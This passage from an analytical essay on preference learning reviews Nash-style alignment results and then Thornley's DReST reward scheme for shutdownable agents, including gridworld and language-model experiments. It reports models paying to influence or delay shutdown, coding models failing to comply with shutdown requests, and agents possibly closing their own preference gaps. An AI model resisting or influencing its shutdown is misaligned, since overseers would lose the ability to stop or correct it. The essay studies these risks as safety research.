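Two other proposals change the game. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes it sequential, with one policy committing first and the other responding. Horwitz and colleagues object to averaging, because an output that some people love and others hate can have the same win rate as one that nearly everybody finds acceptable. They let each player give more weight to bad results, and report safer policies with no significant loss in win rate. This change would help with the letters. A player who judged each letter only by its worst match-up would score A+ and B at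 0.5 each and A at 0.1, so A+ would have no lead over B even while the opponent still wrote A.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied self-play to image generators and report that it consistently beat existing preference-based methods. However, their practical loss is DPO's logistic loss with the previous policy mixed into the reference. At each step it still fits one implicit score per image, although the comparisons are between images that the latest policy produced.

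The most careful recent test of a Nash-style method is in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). Tsai, Nanda and colleagues reimplemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which a different group introduced in 2024, and ran it for three rounds on two small models. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both the judge and the opponent.

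| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

These are large gains, but it is hard to attribute them to the game. GPT-4o also rated the training outputs and supplied a model answer to every prompt, and leaving out those answers was one of several changes that each lowered scores by 6 to 10 points. Every result comes from a single run. Switching between two learning rates alone changed win rates against an older opponent by 5 to 10 points, and two rival methods, one of them also Nash-style, scored below the untrained model. Tsai and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions about those two. Mistral's answers also grew to more than five times their original length, which the adjustment may not fully correct for.

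They also didn't compare DNO with reinforcement learning on a reward model, so the experiment can't show whether Nash-style training beats that standard method. Results from other groups don't show this either. Tsai and colleagues cite 42.6 per cent on AlpacaEval for a Nash-style method called INPO and 44.7 per cent for SimPO, which uses an ordinary implicit reward, but the two started from different versions of Llama 3 8B. The evidence so far is clearer for collecting new comparisons from the current policy than for the game formulation, and a developer can also collect such comparisons when using Bradley-Terry scores.

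Practical DNO also departs from the game by having the annotator rate each output from 0 to 6, because estimating each output's win rate against the policy would take many comparisons. An output rated at least 5 becomes a winner, usually paired with outputs rated at least two points lower, and the policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. Whether the pairs preserve the reader's preference gaps depends on the ratings. If A+, B and A were rated 6, 5 and 4, the only pair would be A+ over A, which is the reader's only preference. If they were rated 6, 6 and 4, the data would also include B over A. If they were rated 6, 5 and 5, there would be no pairs, and the data would omit the reader's preference.

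## Rewarding an agent for having preference gaps

An agent can split its choices between two options if their rewards tie exactly, as in the rule that gave a reward of 1 for sending any letter without a plainly better draft. But a small error in one of those rewards is enough to make the agent favor one option. A reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) gives the agent more reward for splitting its choices. The agent still gets a single number each time, yet the training produces preference gaps. This is the strongest evidence that a scalar reward doesn't force an agent's preferences to be complete.

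### No preference about how long to run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that have preferences between many pairs of trajectories (whole runs from start to shutdown) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent should have no reason to use resources to stay switched on. For example, an agent that wants money in its user's bank account prefers a one-day run that earns $3 to a one-day run that earns $2. It has no preference between either of these and a two-day run, whether the two-day run earns $5 or $500.

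Thornley's agent has wider preference gaps than the reader of the condolence letters, because the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, however much one of them is improved.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose stochastically, sometimes X and sometimes Y. An agent that picks X 60 per cent of the time therefore lacks a preference. Other theorists assume that an agent without a preference sticks with the status quo, but Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo.

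Stochastic choice could also come from indifference, so Thornley and colleagues rely on a version of the small-improvement test. If an agent always picks a long run with two coins over a long run with one, but chooses stochastically between a short run and either long run, it can't be indifferent in both cases.

### How the reward works

The agent plays a series of rounds in the same environment, collecting coins and choosing how long each run lasts. It can't tell the rounds apart or remember its earlier choices. In round $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

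$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by $m$ makes the maximum total reward, before the discount, the same for every length. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward falls each time the agent repeats a length.

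With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that always collects everything it can earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns $0.9^{1/2} \approx 0.949$ if it repeats the first length and $0.9^{-1/2} \approx 1.054$ if it switches.

| Policy | Round 1 | Round 2, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the same length | 1 | 0.949 | 1.949 |
| Choose each length half the time | 1 | 1.001 | 2.001 |
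| Switch every time (needs memory) | 1 | 1.054 | 2.054 |

Without memory, the agent can't switch reliably, so the best it can do is randomise evenly. If it chooses the long run with probability $p$, its expected total is $1.949 + 0.211\,p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. If each run had a fixed reward, the total would be linear in $p$, and randomising could never do better than always choosing the best run.

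This method depends on the agent's lack of memory. Thornley points out that if an agent can always tell which state it is in, and its reward depends only on that state and its action, some deterministic policy is optimal. Training could then give the agent complete preferences, on the behavioural definition.

A Bradley-Terry model can't supply this reward by scoring single runs. It gives each output one score for a given prompt, but here the same run can earn 0.949 or 1.054 in situations that look identical to the agent. The model could instead score whole series of runs, giving varied series higher scores than repetitive ones. That ranking of series would be complete, but the highest-scoring policy would still have no preference between a short run and a long one.

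A developer could apply the same method to the condolence letters, with warm and restrained styles in place of short and long runs. The reward would fall each time the agent repeated a style, and $m$ would be the quality of the best available letter in that style. The best policy would always choose A+ over A and would split evenly between B and either of them, as the reader does. Unlike the reader, it would still split evenly if the warm letter were much better.

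### Where the optimality theorem fails

Thornley and colleagues measure how well an agent does with two scores. Its usefulness is the average share of the available coins that it collects, given the length it has chosen. Its neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length,

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l),$$

which, with two lengths, is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. They present a theorem that, in any series of more than one round, every policy with the highest expected total reward has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality.

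The claim about usefulness is correct, because the discount is always positive and collecting more coins at a given length therefore always helps. The claim about neutrality is true for two rounds and two lengths but fails for some longer series. With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, a policy that collects everything it can has an expected total over 64 rounds of

$$\sum_{n=0}^{63}\frac{p\,(1-0.1p)^n + (1-p)(0.9+0.1p)^n}{0.9^{\,n/2}}.$$

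This is 18.8 for always choosing the same length, 66.9 for an even split and 67.6 for a 70 to 30 split. The uneven split earns the most because lengths the agent has rarely chosen earn very large rewards late in a series. A length that the agent had avoided for 63 rounds would earn 27.6 in the last round. Making the agent's choice more even in one round can therefore lower the rewards it expects later, which the proof assumes can't happen. With 32 rounds, an even split beats both a 60 to 40 and a 70 to 30 split.

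The error seems to matter little in practice, since agents trained on series of 64 rounds still learned to split their choices almost evenly between lengths. A likely reason is that the learning algorithm credits each choice mainly with the reward from its own round. The less common length then earns more per choice, which moves the agent back towards an even split.

For such a learner, the method also tolerates errors in the rewards. If one length paid 10 per cent more than the other, the agent would settle at choosing it about 51 per cent of the time. If it paid ten times as much, the agent would choose it about 85 per cent of the time, for a neutrality of 0.62. This is consistent with an experiment in which Thornley and colleagues dropped the division by $m$ and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither length paid more than ten times as much as the other.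 (A neutrality of 0.5 is still quite lopsided, with the agent choosing one length 89 per cent of the time.)

### From stochastic choice to leaving shutdown alone

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent can choose stochastically between short and long runs without resisting shutdown half the time. They say a capable agent in the real world always chooses between gambles rather than runs of known length, because every length has some chance of occurring whether the agent resists or allows shutdown.

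The argument then relies on the principle that an agent won't pay to change the odds of getting one option rather than another if it has no preference between them. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours. You wouldn't bribe the person serving to bias the wheel. An agent that did something similar would waste its money, because it could shift the odds for free by changing how often it picks each option when it has a free choice.

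For example, suppose an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or pay to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Action | Short run | Long run | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% chance, 2 coins | 10% chance, 10 coins | 2.8 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 10% chance, 1 coin | 90% chance, 9 coins | 8.2 |

An agent that maximises expected coins pays, but one that satisfies the principle doesn't, because paying costs it a coin whichever length it gets. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, so an agent that satisfies the principle should almost never resist. Thornley and colleagues call the argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

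Thornley shows that, under further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each run length. Thornley adds that such an agent's preferences are complete in deployment, because its preference gaps are between runs of known length, and in practice it chooses only between gambles, which it can rank.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that move around a small grid containing coins and a button that delays the end of the run. In the main example, a run lasts four steps by default and eight if the agent presses the button. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins.

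The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, with an average neutrality of 0.20 and usefulness of 0.94. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, and learned to collect coins about as quickly. But each grid had its own agents, so no single agent faced all the choices needed for a small-improvement test.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural-network agents on many grids with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. On the new grids, the DReST agents had a usefulness of 0.74 with both algorithms and a neutrality of 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. The ordinary agents' neutrality was close to zero.

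Unexpectedly, the DReST agents were also more useful than the ordinary agents, by 11 per cent when trained with PPO and 18 per cent when trained with A2C. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing stochastically helps prevent overfitting.

### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task.

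Another 500 prompts tested whether the models would influence shutdown when doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for every run length, as in the button example. The training prompts had no such choices.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
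| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

An earlier version of the experiment used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and described the choice as influencing a human overseer. Training cut the rate from 91 to 47 per cent.

The later results only partly support the prediction that training on runs of known length affects choices about shutdown. In theory, the agent should never pay to influence shutdown. A model that pays 30 per cent of the time is choosing stochastically, so on the behavioural definition it lacks a preference between paying and leaving shutdown alone.

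These are also small models answering multiple-choice questions. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test by inserting shutdown requests into recorded coding work and letting the model check that each request is genuine. The seven current models tested failed to comply in up to 11.7 per cent of cases, but none was a DReST model.

### The cost to performance

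The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality can greatly reduce an agent's payoff. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 100. A neutral agent picks each run half the time and averages 50.5, and its loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. The usefulness score doesn't capture this loss because each run is compared only with others of the same length. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who refuses to pay tax because they would be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that refusing makes jail more likely.

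Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and plan to test how well neutral agents pursue goals without this adjustment. In reply to worries about usefulness, Thornley says that a deployed agent would work as if it couldn't affect when it was shut down, much as you might work if you were certain that you couldn't affect when you died. It would still try to do well for as long as it ran, and wouldn't toss a coin to decide when to stop.

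This reply reduces the drawback but doesn't remove it, because the agent still gives up whatever it could gain by spending resources to keep running. Sometimes the training is meant to have this effect, but sometimes running longer would be harmless and useful. For example, an agent might decline to pay a small fee to keep its server on overnight, even if its user would gladly have paid. If the user asked it to pay and it preferred to follow instructions, it would have a reason to pay however long the run lasted.

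### A preference gap or a trained habit

On the behavioural definition, lacking a preference consists in choosing stochastically, so it is no objection that DReST merely teaches an agent to toss coins. But this definition also makes the result easier to achieve. It classifies an agent with a weak preference and noisy choices as lacking a preference, and a reader who has a gap but always picks the shorter letter as having a preference.

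The definition also makes a language model's preferences depend on its sampling settings. Cullen and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly. At temperature 0, the same model would always choose the more probable option, even if that option had a probability of only 50.2 per cent, so a near-even split would count as a preference.

The shutdown test provides better evidence than the even splits do, because a model that had only learned to choose at random would accept lower scores to influence shutdown about half the time. Training moved Qwen from above half to well below it, and moved Llama further below half. In control questions, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score for every length, was close to indifferent when it left the scores unchanged, and weakly disfavoured it when it lowered them. This is roughly what the theory predicts. Llama tended not to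 influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score for every length, so it may have learned a more general habit of leaving shutdown alone.

A fuller test would be the step-by-step one proposed earlier, which keeps the short run fixed and improves the long run at each step. If a trained model has the gap that Thornley describes, its choices should stay close to an even split throughout.

### Whether later training would remove the gaps

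Developers might train a model with DReST and later use ordinary preference training to improve its style or helpfulness. None of the published DReST experiments tests whether the preference gaps would remain after that second round of training.

If the later comparisons include choices about how long to run, the gaps are clearly at risk. If 60 per cent of labellers choose an answer in which the agent keeps running over one in which it stops, training on a Bradley-Terry reward at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the chance of the first answer from 50 to 98 per cent. Comparisons about unrelated matters, such as the wording of condolence letters, would not directly train the choice of how long to run, but they could still affect it, depending on how the network generalises.

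In the existing experiments, DReST came after preference training. Llama's developers had already used DPO to train their chat models, and one pass through the DReST prompts still produced near-even splits. Earlier training on comparisons didn't prevent DReST from creating the gaps, but how easily DReST created them suggests that later training might remove them just as easily. Developers could reduce this risk by using DReST last, or by continuing it during preference training and testing the model's choices about shutdown afterwards.

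An agent might also close its own preference gaps to avoid the losing trades described earlier. Thornley replies that the agent only needs to make a plan and stick to it to avoid them. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's preferences then depend on its past choices, but all that matters here is that developers can train an agent to do it. The reply removes one reason for an agent to close its gaps, but a developer's later training could still close them.
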